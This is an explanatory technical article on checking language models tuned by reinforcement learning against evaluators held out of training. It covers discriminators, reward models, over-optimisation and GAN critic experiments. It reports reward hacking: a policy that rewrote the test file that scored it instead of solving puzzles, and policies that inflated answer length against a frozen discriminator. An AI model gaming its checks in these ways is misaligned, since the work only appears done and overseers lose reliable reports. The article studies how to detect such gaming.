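# Validating RL-tuned text with held-out evaluators

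## The evaluator inside training and the evaluator outside it

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to tune a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes something, a second program scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In arithmetic or programming, the second program can check the answer. No such checker exists for a good story or a clear explanation, so developers use another machine-learning system: a classifier, a model of human preferences, or a language model with grading instructions. These systems make mistakes, and the optimiser reinforces whatever raises the score, which exploiting a mistake can do as well as better writing.

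A rising score from the evaluator used in training is poor evidence on its own. The natural check is to score the same text with an evaluator that had no part in the training. The two can disagree badly: a classifier used as the reward may rate a model's text as close to human, while a new classifier trained from scratch on the same text still easily separates it from human writing.

The *policy* is the language model being tuned, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of it saved at one training step. The *in-loop evaluator* supplies the *training reward*, the score that the policy is tuned to increase. A *held-out evaluator* is one whose scores have not influenced training or the choice of checkpoint.

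### One step of training

In each training step, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. The in-loop evaluator scores every response, and the optimiser updates the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each, for a total of 1,024 texts, and discarded them after a single update.

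"Did well" here means well compared with the other responses to the same prompt. Much of the recent work uses an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In the version that Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, response *i* in a group gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose four stories score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4, so the optimiser makes the last story more likely and the other three less likely. It has no information about why the last one scored 0.8. If the evaluator happens to overrate gloomy endings, and that story has one, the policy drifts towards gloomy endings.

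Many runs also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which is the average amount by which the policy's log-probability for its own text exceeds the starting model's.

### What supplies the score

A *reward model* learns from human choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual procedure: starting with a model that can already follow instructions, collecting people's preferences between responses, training the reward model on them, and optimising the policy against its scores. A *judge* is a language model prompted or tuned to grade text. For story writing, Damani and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to pick the better of two stories, one written by the policy and one by a person.

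A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to tell the policy's text from reference text, which may come from people or from a stronger "teacher" model. Its advantage is that it needs only good examples, not ratings. However, a high score means only that the text looks like the reference text.

Most discriminators and reward models have two parts. The *backbone* is a large network, usually a language model, that turns a text into a list of numbers, its features. The *head* is a small final layer that turns the features into a score. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. Their discriminator began as a copy of the small model with a head added, and the head scored each response from the features at its last token (word-piece). Damani and colleagues also added a head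 to a copy of the model they were tuning. In both designs, the discriminator starts with the same features as the model being tuned.

Bou and colleagues used a language model without adding a separate head. They restricted its answer to "A" for a reference text or "B" for a generated one, and used its probability of "A" as the reward. They call this model a judge, but it functions as a discriminator because they keep retraining it to tell the two kinds of text apart.

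### The alternating loop

A discriminator trained once and then frozen goes out of date as the policy's text changes. The remedy, training the discriminator alongside the policy, predates current language models. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. In 2016 Ho and Ermon applied the idea to sequences of actions, as generative adversarial imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the learner earns a high reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as an expert's. Text posed an extra difficulty because sampling a word is a discrete step through which no gradient flows. SeqGAN got around this in 2017 by using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

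Early text versions used small models. The revival with large ones dates from 2025 and 2026, and the loop of Chi and colleagues is a fair specimen. They first warm up both networks for one pass through the data: the policy by ordinary imitation of the teacher's answers, the discriminator by telling the two apart. Then, batch after batch, the policy answers the prompts, the optimiser updates it with the discriminator's score as reward, and the discriminator takes a training step of its own on the loss

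−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(policy's answer)),

where D is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer outscores the policy's by a wide margin.

This loop has many variants. Damani and colleagues train the discriminator on single texts, labelled human or machine, and multiply its probability that a text is human by the pass-or-fail result of a separate checker, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. *GLARE* (2026) applies the loop to continuations of meetings, with a discriminator that ranks a real continuation above several from the current policy. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) has the developer choose which features of a response the discriminator may use, and refits the discriminator on recent policy text.

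Chi and colleagues compared training against a frozen discriminator with training against an updated one. With the frozen discriminator, the policy began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, in a style far from the teacher's. With the updated one, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. This is good evidence that updating closes a crude loophole like length, but weaker evidence that it closes subtler ones, which a plot of the run would not necessarily reveal.

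Developers also deliberately limit the discriminator's accuracy. If it separates the two kinds of text too well, nearly every response gets the same low score and the policy learns little. Damani and colleagues therefore update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, and Bou and colleagues skip updates under a similar rule. The discriminator accuracy in a training log thus partly reflects the developer's settings, so a middling figure does not mean the policy's text is hard to recognise.

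### What "held out" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for prompts, for reference text and for evaluators, and each of these guards against a different failure.

New prompts show whether the policy's behaviour carries over to requests outside its training set, but a trick that exploits the reward can carry over too. Damani and colleagues used a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, then return both its solution and the file that tests it. The training reward ran the returned test file. A policy trained on that reward alone rewrote the test instead of solving the puzzles. New puzzles would not expose this, since rewriting the test works on any puzzle, but a different evaluator, the original test file, did. The average gap between the scores from the returned and original test files stayed above 96% for every run that used only the flawed test as reward,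 with or without a KL penalty, and fell to 1% when the reward also included a discriminator.

Careful experiments distinguish unseen prompts from held-out evaluators. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) scores the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, using two reward models: the one in the training loop and another that stands in for the true reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), which studies image generators, tests a tuned model under reward functions it was not tuned on, then repeats the test with unseen prompts.

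Testing an evaluator on new human text guards against memorisation, because a discriminator that has memorised its human examples will fail on others. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a judge. A language model revised the instructions for writing grading rubrics until the rubrics scored expert-written sections of scientific papers above machine-written ones. On papers kept out of that process, the experts' margin still rose from −4.2 to +2.76. But an evaluator can score every new human text correctly and still overrate some kind of text that no human writes, and training constantly pushes the policy to find such text.

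Only a new evaluator can test for this. Li and colleagues then trained a policy against two successive rounds of rubrics and kept a third round for assessment, with a different judge from the one used in training. They scaled scores so that the human original gets 10. On the first rubric the policy rose from 8.1 to 11.3, which would make it better than the experts. On the second it stayed at 10.4. On the third it rose from 8.4 to 9.6, so the policy did improve by this measure, but much less than the first rubric suggests. Some of the shortfall arises because they designed the third rubric to find the trained policy's remaining faults. However, the same procedure produced all three rubrics, and Li and colleagues concede that the rubrics may still favour their own model.

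An evaluator can also lose its held-out status after training. Chi and colleagues report scores from GPT-4o, which never served as a reward, but they also chose each checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, subject to a length limit. The reported scores are therefore biased upward by an unknown amount. Their human comparison is less affected by this bias. In almost every pairing, annotators preferred the adversarially trained model more than half the time and the rival less than 30% of the time.

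### Overfitting and over-optimisation

On a chart, both failures show a training curve rising while another curve fails to follow. Lambert distinguishes them by what the second curve measures. In *overfitting*, both curves measure the same thing on different data, and the score fails to carry over to the new data. In *over-optimisation*, the score does carry over, but it has stopped tracking the goal. The policy with the rewritten test file had not overfitted, because the skill it learned was general, though it was the wrong skill.

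*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses the term "over-optimisation" for optimising so hard against a reward model that the true objective suffers. Its experiments measured the effect using a second reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the scores from the reward model optimised against in training and the held-out reward model to measure over-optimisation.

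In practice, over-optimisation and overfitting can be hard to tell apart. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer showed up on the second. The policy was over-optimised because it had learned to exploit the quirks of one reward model. But some of those quirks presumably arose because that reward model had overfitted its half of the data. If the people who supplied the preferences were too fond of long answers, both reward models would have learned that bias, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

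Over-optimisation also doesn't always follow the familiar curve in which quality rises, peaks and falls, so someone who waits for a peak before worrying could wait too long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a toy case with only five possible outputs, which is small enough to compute everything exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31. With a proxy that overrates rare bad outputs, a flexible optimiser raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. A more constrained optimiser on the same proxy ends at 0.60. With a different proxy, whose largest error falls on an output that was common from the start, even the constrained optimiser can reach a true reward of 0.04 while the proxy reward is 0.87.

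### Closer to the reference, or better?

Held-out evaluators test whether the policy's text has come closer to the reference text and whether it is better. The test for closeness uses a *fresh classifier*, a held-out discriminator that starts from new weights and trains on the outputs of a frozen checkpoint. Testing quality requires a held-out reward model, a judge, human raters, or an exact check where one exists.

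The evaluators inside and outside training sometimes agree. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to multiply four-digit numbers, using as its only reward a discriminator's score for whether an answer looked like a reference answer. With sufficiently capable discriminators, the policy matched one trained on exact correctness. An answer that is just a number leaves little room for style, so the reliable way to resemble the references is to be correct.

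With freer text, a policy can do well on the evaluator used in training but not on one outside it, whether training rewards quality or resemblance. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy to write stories that a judge would prefer, a different and stronger judge, GPT-5.5, also gave it the highest win rate of any method against human stories. But the same policy was the farthest from human writing on a set of 15 stylistic features, and more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, against 10% of the human ones. On bug fixing, a policy they trained only to resemble human repairs learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its repairs were no more often correct. Similarly, Chi and colleagues found that plain imitation of the teacher's answers produced more word-for-word overlap with the teacher than adversarial training did, but lower GPT-4o scores.

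Depending on the judge, the two questions can even have opposite answers. Li and colleagues asked strong language models to choose between an expert's section of a paper and a machine's version of it. The judges picked the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. With rubrics that a language model had written in the ordinary way, the machine's version won every time. Li and colleagues consider the experts' writing better and call the machine text slop, but a policy that moved closer to the expert writing would get worse scores from those judges.

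## What an in-loop discriminator's score measures

A short formula gives the score that an ideal discriminator, with unlimited training data and no limit on what it can compute, would assign to any text. Real discriminators deviate from this formula in several ways, and each deviation can let the training reward improve while a fresh classifier can still tell the texts apart.

### A ratio of two probabilities

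For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the reference source responds with the text y, and q(y) the probability that the policy does. If the discriminator gets equal numbers of texts from each, training pushes its output D(y) towards the value that maximises

p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y)).

The derivative with respect to D(y) is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

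When a discriminator is trained on equal numbers of reference and policy texts, its optimal score for a text is the text's probability under the reference divided by the sum of its probabilities under the reference and the policy. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A text four times as probable under the reference as under the policy scores 0.8. If the two sources produce every text equally often, every score is 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance.

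The odds D*/(1 − D*) equal the density ratio p/q. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot controllers to imitate a teacher, uses the logarithm of these odds as its reward. Other projects use log D or −log(1 − D), which rank texts in the same order but space the scores differently.

The average of log(p/q) over the policy's text is minus the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, so it is negative while the two differ and zero only when they match. If developers could retrain a discriminator to its optimum after every policy update, a rising reward would therefore be good evidence that the policy's text was approaching the reference.

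Many text discriminators, like that of Chi and colleagues, train on pairs of answers. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive the optimum for this case. Take two possible responses, i and j, with scores r_i and r_j, and let d = r_i − r_j. With probability p_i q_j the teacher writes i and the policy writes j; with probability p_j q_i it is the other way round. These two cases contribute

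p_i q_j log(1 + e^(−d)) + p_j q_i log(1 + e^d)

to the loss, which is smallest at d = log(p_i/q_i) − log(p_j/q_j). One scoring rule satisfies this for every pair at once:

r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c,

where c can differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, each with some probability under both sources, and a scoring function free to take any values.

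The constant c has no effect on the policy, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, but it does affect the training log. Nothing in the loss determines c, so it can drift and raise the average reward without any change in the policy's text. The raw height of a pairwise reward curve therefore means little.

### A frozen discriminator goes out of date

In these formulas, q is the distribution of the policy that wrote the discriminator's training samples, so the score can change with those samples even when the text and the teacher stay the same. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the current policy 20%. The optimal score for a correct answer then exceeds that for an incorrect one by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the policy samples instead come from earlier versions that were right half of the time, the mixture is right 35% of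 the time and the gap shrinks to 2.01.

The error can be much worse than a wrong estimate of the gap between policy and human text. Suppose that 50% of human texts and 90% of the policy's texts contain a bulleted list, and that the discriminator uses only this feature. If it sees equal numbers of each, its best estimate of the probability that a text is human is 0.36 with a list and 0.83 without one, and it classifies 70% of texts correctly. The reward therefore favours dropping lists. If the developers freeze the discriminator, this remains true after the policy reaches the human rate of 50%, and the policy may stop writing lists altogether. The frozen discriminator then classifies every policy text and half of the human texts as human, so its accuracy falls to 25%. A new classifier using the same feature would reach 75%, because only human texts now contain lists.

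*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports a run that trained a policy against a frozen discriminator. The discriminator scored responses on eight features, including length, and gave longer responses higher scores. Over training, the policy's mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert responses, written by GPT-5.1, averaged 532. On unseen prompts, the chance that a random expert response outscored a random policy response (the AUC) fell to 0.076, so the policy response scored higher in about 92% of pairs. In a matching run with a regularly refitted discriminator, the mean length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC was about 0.54.

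Comparisons by a separate language-model judge also indicated that the first run had gone wrong. Both runs started from a checkpoint that beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Training against the frozen discriminator lowered this win rate to 58.1%, and training against the refitted one raised it to 85.8%. When the researchers removed length from the features, freezing made almost no difference (83.7% against 84.6%). An outdated discriminator apparently does harm only when it overrates something that the policy can easily produce more of.

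The frozen discriminator of Chi and colleagues, which the policy exploited with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, seems to have failed in the same way. They had trained it reasonably well, with two passes through the data and answers from a policy that had already finished its warm-up. But policies trained by imitation alone averaged only about 320 tokens on similar prompts, so the discriminator had probably had little or no training on answers four times as long and was extrapolating when it scored them.

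### An updated discriminator can forget

Regularly updating the discriminator causes a different problem, because it is then trained on the latest policy text. Ma and colleagues describe a policy that can answer a prompt correctly, invent something, or refuse. Suppose it used to invent things and an update shifts it towards refusals. The discriminator's new training batches now contain refusals and hardly any inventions, so little keeps its score for inventions low. If that score drifts upwards, the policy can increase its reward by inventing things again.

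As a remedy, they keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and policy answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The policy still trains only on new responses. Damani and colleagues also mix older samples into their discriminator's batches to reduce forgetting.

To measure the effect, Ma and colleagues tested each discriminator on new pairs just before every update. They counted how often it scored the teacher's answer above the policy's:

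| Discriminator's policy samples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Minimum | Readings below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | 0.894 | 0.087 | 0.414 | 6 |
| Half from the pool | 0.903 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 1 |

At the 0.414 reading, the discriminator scored the policy's answer higher than the teacher's in most pairs. Anyone who chose that checkpoint for its high training reward would have thought the policy was more teacher-like than the teacher. The average over the run was 0.894, so it is more likely that the discriminator temporarily failed than that the policy briefly improved that much.

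The comparison is weak evidence about forgetting in particular. Each method was run only once, for 748 updates, successive readings are not independent, and the two policies diverged during training, so the discriminators were given different text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge these limits. In another test, they avoided the last problem by having the final discriminator from each run score the same responses, eight for each of 128 unseen prompts. The average rank correlation within a prompt was 0.80. The discriminators' rankings of which responses were more teacher-like therefore differed noticeably, even though both had the same starting point and teacher. With only one pair of discriminators, it is hard to say how much of that difference comes from the pool and how much from chance.

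Old samples also bias the score. In the bulleted-list example, suppose the policy's rate of using lists has fallen from 90% to the human rate of 50%, but half of the discriminator's policy samples predate the change. Lists then occur in 70% of the mixture, so the optimal score is still lower with a list (0.42) than without one (0.63). The reward therefore keeps pushing the policy to use fewer lists, even though it already matches the human rate. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the reward more accurate if it removes more variance than the squared bias it adds. They assume this condition holds, and their experiments support it only indirectly: policies trained with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher on average, under three separate judges. A slightly outdated reward may well be better for training, but it is still a biased measure of the current policy.

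### Features the discriminator does not use

A discriminator can be up to date and still miss a difference. Call the bulleted list feature A, and add an independent feature B, such as a closing question. Before training, B is a little more common in the policy's text than in human text. During training it becomes much more common:

| | Human text | Policy before | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|
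| Texts with feature A | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Texts with feature B | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Best accuracy using A only | | 70% | 50% |
| Best accuracy using A and B | | 70% | 75% |

The accuracies come from guessing, for each kind of text, whichever source produces it more often. Before training, texts with A come more often from the policy and texts without A more often from people, whether or not B is present. Ignoring B therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, though it makes the probabilities slightly less exact. After training, A no longer helps tell the sources apart. A classifier that uses B gets 90% of the human texts and 60% of the policy's right, an average of 75%.

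The policy has become easier to recognise, as a fresh classifier's accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The training log suggests complete success because the discriminator's accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. Both figures are correct, but the discriminator's accuracy covers only A. The reward ignores B, so it doesn't counteract whatever makes B more common, perhaps a side effect of dropping lists.

Developers sometimes deliberately withhold a feature from the discriminator. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded the policy only for harmony and for obeying a few rules, it repeated a small set of safe chords. They then added a discriminator that compares the policy's chords with those in real songs, but didn't show it the melody,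 so that it would learn what chord sequences are like in general. The discriminator raised chord diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs, and twelve musicians who played with the system rated it above an earlier one for adaptation speed and for their sense of control.

However, the melody note belonged to the chord in only 49.7% of the policy's frames, compared with 72.7% in real songs. A classifier with access to both parts could use this difference, but the in-loop discriminator received only the chords. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the discriminator's reward, the figure fell to 45.6% and diversity did not improve. Leaving out the melody was reasonable because they had other rewards for harmony, but it means a chord sequence can get a perfect realism score while clashing with the melody.

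The same limit applies to the AUC of 0.54 in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. The discriminator uses eight features, which are two grades from another language model, several topic proportions and the length. A policy could match the experts on all of them and still open every response with the same phrase. The discriminator can also miss differences within the eight features, because it can use only their values, squares and pairwise products. In the reported runs that started from a fine-tuned model, a separate measure of the distance between the policy's and the experts' feature distributions increased under regular refitting.

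Training against a discriminator that sees the full text can still leave differences between the policy's answers and the teacher's. The discriminator of Chi and colleagues could use length, and regular updating did prevent the runaway answers. But on the main test set, their largest policy's average answer grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's average was 329. On the other three test sets, its answers began longer than the teacher's and grew longer still. Chi and colleagues describe this as keeping the original model's lengths, which fits two of the test sets reasonably well but not the main one. The discriminator may have failed to detect the extra length, or it may have penalised it less than it rewarded other features of the longer answers. In either case, length would be an obvious first feature to test with a fresh classifier.

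### Settings that make training stable

The most accurate discriminator is not always the best one to train against. Chi and colleagues found that replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the trained policy's GPT-4o score from 48.9 to 47.8. Doubling the discriminator's size did not help with a larger policy either.

A low learning rate keeps training steady by limiting how much a single batch can change the discriminator. Chi and colleagues used 1e-6, and Damani and colleagues used 5e-7. A low rate also makes the discriminator slower to respond to new patterns in the policy's text. If the policy changes faster than the discriminator can adapt, the score reflects a mixture of past policies, even if the discriminator isn't trained on a pool of old samples.

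Conditional updates have a stronger effect. Wu and colleagues updated their discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200, and then only when the average of −log(1 − D) over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0. If the policy's chords all got the same score, that score would have to be above 0.63 to trigger an update. An optimal discriminator gives 0.5 to text it cannot distinguish from the reference. So after the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only when it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than not, which an optimal one would never do on average. This happened 27 times during the last 800 policy updates, or about once every thirty. Between updates, the reward can rise simply because the discriminator's errors go uncorrected.

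Each discriminator update in this system consists of eight gradient steps, and the logged accuracy is the average over all eight. Wu and colleagues note that this gives a higher figure than measuring before each step would. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy before the update, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable.

*Label smoothing* replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values, to discourage overconfidence. *TAD* uses 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the policy. Repeating the earlier derivation with these targets gives

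D(y) = (0.9 p(y) + 0.1 q(y)) / (p(y) + q(y)).

Smoothing doesn't change the order of the scores or the 0.5 that marks equal probability, so an ideal discriminator loses no accuracy. But no score can fall below 0.1. A text 100 times as probable under the policy as under the teacher scores 0.108, and one a million times as probable scores 0.100. The average score therefore doesn't show how obvious the policy's worst giveaways are. Scores from runs with different smoothing are also on different scales.

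### Fooling rates need an acceptance rate

Some projects report how often the discriminator accepts the policy's text as reference text. This *fooling rate* is hard to interpret without the *acceptance rate*, which is how often the same discriminator accepts genuine reference text.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the discriminator. The discriminator is prompted to say whether it wrote a given answer itself, and the reward is the log of the probability it assigns to "yes". It isn't trained on the policy's text, so the density-ratio formula applies only loosely. The fooling rate rose from 17.6% to 22.3% on commonsense questions and from 66.0% to 78.0% on database queries. The policy seems to have learned to imitate DeepSeek's database queries well, but largely failed to imitate its commonsense answers.

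DeepSeek accepted 34.7% of its own answers to the commonsense questions and 96.3% of its own queries. With equal numbers of teacher and policy texts, the expected accuracy is the average of this acceptance rate and the policy's rejection rate. After training, it was about 56% for the commonsense questions and 59% for the queries, so the discriminator was close to guessing on both. These figures are approximate because the acceptance rates come from a separate sample of 100 prompts in each domain, but the correction for acceptance rates is far larger than any plausible sampling error.

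An acceptance rate also provides a stopping point for training. A policy that matched the teacher exactly would be accepted as often as the teacher, so a fooling rate well above the acceptance rate suggests exploitation, as the AUC of 0.076 did. This check needs no second evaluator, only unseen reference text scored by the same discriminator at the same step. However, it can't detect differences in a feature that the discriminator ignores. In the two-feature example, the fooling and acceptance rates are equal even though B distinguishes the policy's text from the teacher's.

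In this study, the reward carried information about quality. Accuracy on unseen questions rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points across four domains, although no correct answers were used in training. The density ratio may explain why. On school mathematics, DeepSeek was right 96.3% of the time and the untrained policy 55.7%, so a correct answer is more typical of DeepSeek than of the policy. The researchers also edited correct answers to make them wrong, usually with a tiny change, such as a different final number. DeepSeek gave the correct version the higher score in at least 91.5% of comparisons in every domain, though the researchers point out that it may partly have been reacting to a final answer that contradicted the working above it.

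But the reward also rose for wrong answers. Between the first and second pass through the database questions, the average score of incorrect queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while the average for correct ones stayed near 0.95. In two of the twelve runs, the average score rose between passes while accuracy fell.

Another run, with GPT-5 Mini as the discriminator, failed more visibly. On school mathematics, the fooling rate rose from 84.9% to 88.0% while measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. The policy had begun to write its final answers in a notation that the answer checker rejects, so the failure was one of format and not necessarily of arithmetic, but it did not show up in the training reward. The fooling rate was already about 85% at the start, which left little room for useful learning. Measuring how often GPT-5 Mini accepted its own solutions would have shown how much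 room there was.

### When the fresh classifier is the weaker one

A fresh classifier can be wrong when it disagrees with the in-loop discriminator. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes the optimal discriminator, which requires the true probabilities, from the "empirical" one that developers get by training a particular network on a finite sample. A fresh classifier is also an empirical discriminator, and it has often had much less training than the in-loop one.

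The in-loop discriminator of Ma and colleagues had a warm-up and then 748 updates on batches of 256 comparisons, more than 190,000 comparisons in all. A fresh classifier trained on a few hundred texts from one checkpoint has far less data to learn from. If the policy has an odd habit that shows up in one text in 200, a training set with 200 policy texts will contain about one example, which is too few to learn from. In the two-feature example, the roles then reverse. An in-loop discriminator that has learned B is right 75% of the time, while a fresh classifier that has learned only A is right 50% of the time and detects no problem with the policy.

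Chi and colleagues found indirect evidence that a discriminator needs a lot of training before its scores are useful. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, the final policy's GPT-4o score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below that of plain imitation. They attribute the drop to uninformative feedback. The policy had already been warmed up, which had presumably removed its more obvious differences from the teacher and left the untrained discriminator with subtler ones to detect.

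An in-loop discriminator may also look better only because it has trained on its reference texts several times (three passes, for Chi and colleagues) and memorised them. To compare the two classifiers fairly, researchers need to test both on the same new policy texts and on reference texts that neither has trained on. If either classifier separates them clearly better than chance, the texts differ, whatever the other's result. If neither does, the texts may match, or both classifiers may have missed the difference.

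## What experiments with a second classifier found

Several experiments have measured how much a classifier used to train a model disagrees with one held out of that training. Those from 2017 to 2019 used image generators and small text encoders, and they predate the tuning of large language models by reinforcement learning. Those from 2026 examined a network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. None of these experiments trained a fresh classifier on text from a policy tuned by reinforcement learning, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

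### An independent critic for image generators

In a Wasserstein GAN, a variant of the generative adversarial network, a *critic* takes the discriminator's place. It gives each image x a score f(x), and its estimate of the distance between real and generated images is

W = (mean of f over real images) − (mean of f over generated images).

Training adjusts the critic to make W large and the generator to make it small. A limit on how sharply f can change between similar images stops the critic from inflating W by scaling up its scores. The true distance is the W of the best critic the limit allows. Any other critic gives a lower figure on new images, apart from sampling error, so a small W can mean a good generator or a poor critic.

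In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) used two methods to train the same generator design on handwritten digits and on small photographs of faces. The first was maximum likelihood, which raises the probability that the generator assigns to its training images, and the second was a Wasserstein GAN. They then trained an *independent critic* to distinguish the generated images from those in a validation set. The generator received no gradients from this critic, so it could not adapt to the critic's errors.

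The finished critic then scored two more sets of real images that it had not trained on, the generator's training images and a test set. The training images were much closer to the generated ones than the test images were, whichever way the generator had been trained. A generator that had learned only what faces look like in general should be equally far from both, so the generators had overfitted to their training images. The test images came out only slightly closer than the validation images, which suggests that the critic had not merely memorised its validation images. If it had, it would have given the test images much lower scores.

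This test needed a second critic because the in-loop critic had trained on the same images as the generator. Those images look closer to the generator's output if the generator memorises them, but farther away if the critic memorises them and gives them high scores. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, saw the second effect when they trained on only 1,000 digits. With their version of the method, the in-loop critic's estimate of the distance gradually rose on the training images while it fell on the validation images. They concluded that the critic was overfitting faster than the generator and that its loss could no longer be used to judge image quality. They could detect the critic's overfitting by testing it on new images, but detecting overfitting in the generator took a separate critic trained on a third set of images.

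The independent critic also helped rank the generators. Among those trained by maximum likelihood, it rated the deepest network closest to the validation set, in agreement with the exact probabilities. A shallow and a deep network trained as GANs were about equally far from the validation set by the same measure. Both had trained against the same critic design, and Danihelka and colleagues found in several experiments that the choice of training critic heavily influenced the result.

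Danihelka and colleagues could also check their generators on real images, because the generators assign an exact probability density to any image. A model that treats all pixel values as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each value. The deepest generator trained by maximum likelihood needed 4.27 bits on validation faces. The GAN-trained generators needed more than 8, even though the faces they produced looked more coherent. All 19,867 validation faces had low probabilities under these generators, so a few odd photographs did not cause the result. The generated pixels were too strongly correlated with one another, and the researchers suggest that recognising this may take a more powerful critic. If so, a second critic of the same design could also miss it, even if it were trained independently.

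### Three discriminators, three effects

Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019), in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran an experiment that shows where the disagreement comes from. For each of three image collections, they split the training images in half, trained a generator on the first half, and compared three discriminators that all try to estimate the same kind of distance as the critics above.

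| Discriminator | Training | Gradients to the generator | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alongside the generator | Yes | Nothing by itself: this is the in-loop figure |
| Auxiliary | Alongside the generator, from different starting weights | No | Against the original: the effect of the generator adapting to one particular network |
| Independent | Afterwards, on samples from the finished generator | No | Against the auxiliary: the effect of a generator that keeps changing |

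The independent discriminator can train on either half of the real images. If generated images look closer to the first half, which the generator trained on, than to the second, the generator has probably memorised some of its data. Danihelka and colleagues compare training and test data for the same purpose, but this method trains a separate discriminator for each half.

Adlam and colleagues kept the generator's design fixed and varied the size of the original discriminator from 8 to 256 channels per layer. The generated images appeared to improve as the discriminator grew. The distances measured with the auxiliary and independent discriminators generally shrank, as they should if the images were improving, and correlated with the Fréchet Inception distance, a common measure of image quality that compares real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained image network.

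The original discriminator's estimates did not reflect this improvement. On the two CIFAR collections of small pictures of objects and animals, its estimate on test images stayed near zero at every discriminator size, which is what random scores would give. Taken at face value, an estimate of zero would mean that even the worst generator had matched the real images. The failure was less complete on photographs of faces, where the estimate on test images fell as the discriminator grew.

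Limited capacity cannot fully explain the gap, because the auxiliary discriminator often had exactly the same design as the original and still measured a larger distance. Both trained on the same images, with the same loss, against the same changing generator, but the generator had adapted only to the original. The auxiliary and independent discriminators gave broadly similar results on CIFAR-10, although the independent one often measured larger distances on faces. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the generator optimising against one particular network, and less from the generator changing during training.

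Adlam and colleagues find it puzzling that a generator can improve by training against a discriminator that fails completely on new images. Perhaps each generator update removes whatever difference the discriminator has just found. The discriminator would then score near chance on average, even though its feedback still helped the generator improve. If so, both good and bad generators could produce near-chance scores from the discriminator used in training, and those scores would be little help to a developer trying to tell which kind they have.

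They found no evidence that the generator had overfitted to the training images. At the smallest discriminator size, one comparison between the two halves of the data suggested overfitting, but the gap disappeared when they repeated the test with independent discriminators of a standard size. The image-quality measure also showed little difference between training and test images. They suggest instead that a generator that drives the original discriminator's distance to zero without reducing the auxiliary's has in a sense overfitted to the discriminator. In reward-model terms, this is closer to over-optimisation, because the problem concerns the evaluator and would persist with unlimited training images.

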